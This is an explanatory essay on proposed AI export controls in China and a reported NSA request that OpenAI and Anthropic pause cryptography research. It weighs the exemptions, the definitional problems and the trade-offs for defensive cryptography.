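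Purpose matters more for deciding how strict the control is. A high-performance agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would move from the restricted category to the prohibited one. The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what the government classes as "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, says that size makes no difference in these cases. A small model for managing a power grid could therefore face a stricter rule than a much larger chatbot.

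The cluster entries come closest to the third test project, a library that synchronises thousands of machines. But the number 10,000 refers to the size of the cluster, and a library can run on clusters of many sizes. In November China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model it had trained on 8,192 Chinese-made accelerators, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). Software that synchronises 8,192 chips might need a lot of testing before it works on 10,000, but much of the code would be the same. An official would have to decide whether the limit applies to the largest cluster the software has run on or the largest it could run on.

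玉渊谭天 describes the entry on fast links as covering clusters for "intelligent computing", meaning AI. That wording might exclude a weather service's cluster, unless the service shared it with people training models, as the Swiss weather service does.

The other test projects fare as follows:

- An optimiser or a compiler matches none of the entries in the table by name. But the limits for models apply to a model's "core technology", which might include an unpublished optimiser used to train it.
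- For a processor with more memory bandwidth, the draft would restrict the design if it is advanced enough, for example if it uses a 14-nanometre process or better. It wouldn't restrict the finished chip, because the ministry excludes products made with listed technology, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The American chip rules do restrict exports of finished chips.
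- A tool that uses AI to find security flaws would need a licence, while technology that uses AI to generate malicious code would be prohibited. The 2013 controls on intrusion software left tools that only reported flaws alone, so the Chinese draft is wider.

### The exemption for published work

The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source releases or academic papers. Publishing a restricted technology for the first time still counts as an export, but the ministry would license it automatically. By 23 October the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to 玉渊谭天.

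The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that China wants to support open-source AI and international exchange, and that the exemption is meant to create good conditions for both. The exemption is also practical, because nobody can recall a model that people abroad have already downloaded. Chinese companies also publish some of the leading open models, so a control without this exemption would have hurt the country's industry.

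The exemption covers some of the most capable technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the world's top 10, but DeepSeek has published its weights for anyone to download, so 荣 expects the new rules to have no real effect on it. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt, so its owner would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines.

This is an odd result if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, one of the spokesperson's stated concerns. It makes much more sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from selling secret technology to foreign competitors. A company presumably couldn't get around an outright ban by publishing, because the automatic licences are for exports the law allows.

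The exemption also treats the same knowledge differently depending on how an engineer shares it. China Telecom published a 32-page report with its model, explaining how it had trained on so many chips. 量子位 compares the report to construction plans that others can follow. Once such a method is public, the draft doesn't cover it, even if it works on 10,000 chips. A company that licensed unpublished details of the method to one foreign partner might have to register the deal. Security researchers made a similar complaint about the American proposal on intrusion software in 2015.

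Under a second exemption, a company would not need an export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Installing the same model abroad would count as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports, although a company using its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so ordinary access doesn't count. The exemption therefore leaves distillation largely outside the controls, since distillation requires only a model's answers.

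The public had until 15 November to comment, and the limits may change. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that officials had already revised some of the limits to keep up with the industry. The lawyers now want clearer instructions on how to comply. For example, someone has to choose the tests for an agent's "accuracy", and the result could depend heavily on that choice. The early registrations show that companies could continue to publish models, but they don't show how often officials would refuse a licence for a restricted technology that a company wanted to keep secret.

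### The reported request from the NSA

In the American case there is no public list. On 3 December The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Faisal (2026) summarises the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

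AI had produced two kinds of public results in cryptography that year, one of them mathematical. In July Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

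The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of roughly 18 billion billion. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

The other kind of result was mostly engineering. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that their AI agents had adapted existing open-source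 software to graphics chips and run it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. The 2,048-bit keys in common use remained unbroken.

Neither result necessarily explains the request. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that unpublished findings at the two companies had prompted an NSA warning about encryption that week. Outsiders can't judge whether a pause was proportionate without knowing the findings.

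On 5 December, the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also wrote that they had told the government about the weaknesses, which in their view posed no immediate threat to the public.

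The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the agency's effort as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and said it was not slowing AI. The agency's denial doesn't settle what happened, because it could have asked two companies to pause work on one subject without trying to slow AI in general.

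A company can refuse an informal request like the NSA's, but the public has no text of the request and can't know whether it covers too much or too little. In the 1990s, by contrast, Daniel Bernstein could challenge the government's definition of encryption software in court.

### A model, a subject or a team

The press reports mention both a subject and a team. Pausing the team's work is easier to carry out, since a company knows which employees work on cryptography and can reassign them. It also doesn't affect other engineers. But it wouldn't have stopped Lu, who worked for neither company, from setting the first of the two RSA records.

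A pause on cryptography as a subject would be much harder to define. The RSA records came from making old software run well on graphics chips, as engineers also do for weather models and simulations of molecules. A rule against "new attacks" might miss this work, because the agents adapted existing software. A rule against faster factoring would cover it, but would also cover number theorists who have no interest in breaking encryption. A rule against all cryptography research would also stop people from improving encryption.

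Even a pause limited to attacks would slow some defensive work. Cryptographers come to trust a new scheme after many people have tried and failed to break it. If Anthropic had stopped such research in June, HAWK might have become a standard before anyone found the weakness. Banks and governments would then have had to replace it in systems already in use.

The companies' own safeguards restrict what their models will help with. These safeguards could affect far more people than a pause on one team's research, because anyone might ask a model about encryption. A filter would have to distinguish between a student learning how factoring works, an engineer speeding up number-theory code and someone planning an attack, perhaps based on one function at a time. Anthropic's AI development filter faces much the same problem. A ban on employee research wouldn't affect the students and engineers who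 use the models, but it also wouldn't stop a customer from using a model to find an attack.

A pause on cryptography research would not necessarily stop models from getting better at cryptography either. A developer who improves a model's general mathematics and programming may also improve its code-breaking, without assigning anyone to cryptography. To prevent that, the developer would have to limit the model's general abilities or stop training better models, which would restrict AI development as a whole.

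The best argument for a narrow pause is that it could give banks and hospitals time to replace the encryption they use if the companies have found weaknesses in it. Every extra person who knows the details of those weaknesses makes a leak more likely. American physicists had a similar reason to withhold their fission papers in 1940, when very few people could do such work.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that anyone can count on such conditions now. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The RSA records support this, since two companies set them within 16 days using different AI agents and software that anyone could download as a starting point. The case against delay is less clear for the unpublished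 findings. If they required models that only OpenAI and Anthropic have, a short delay might protect people while engineers replace the weak systems, but it would help much less if another laboratory was about to make the same findings.
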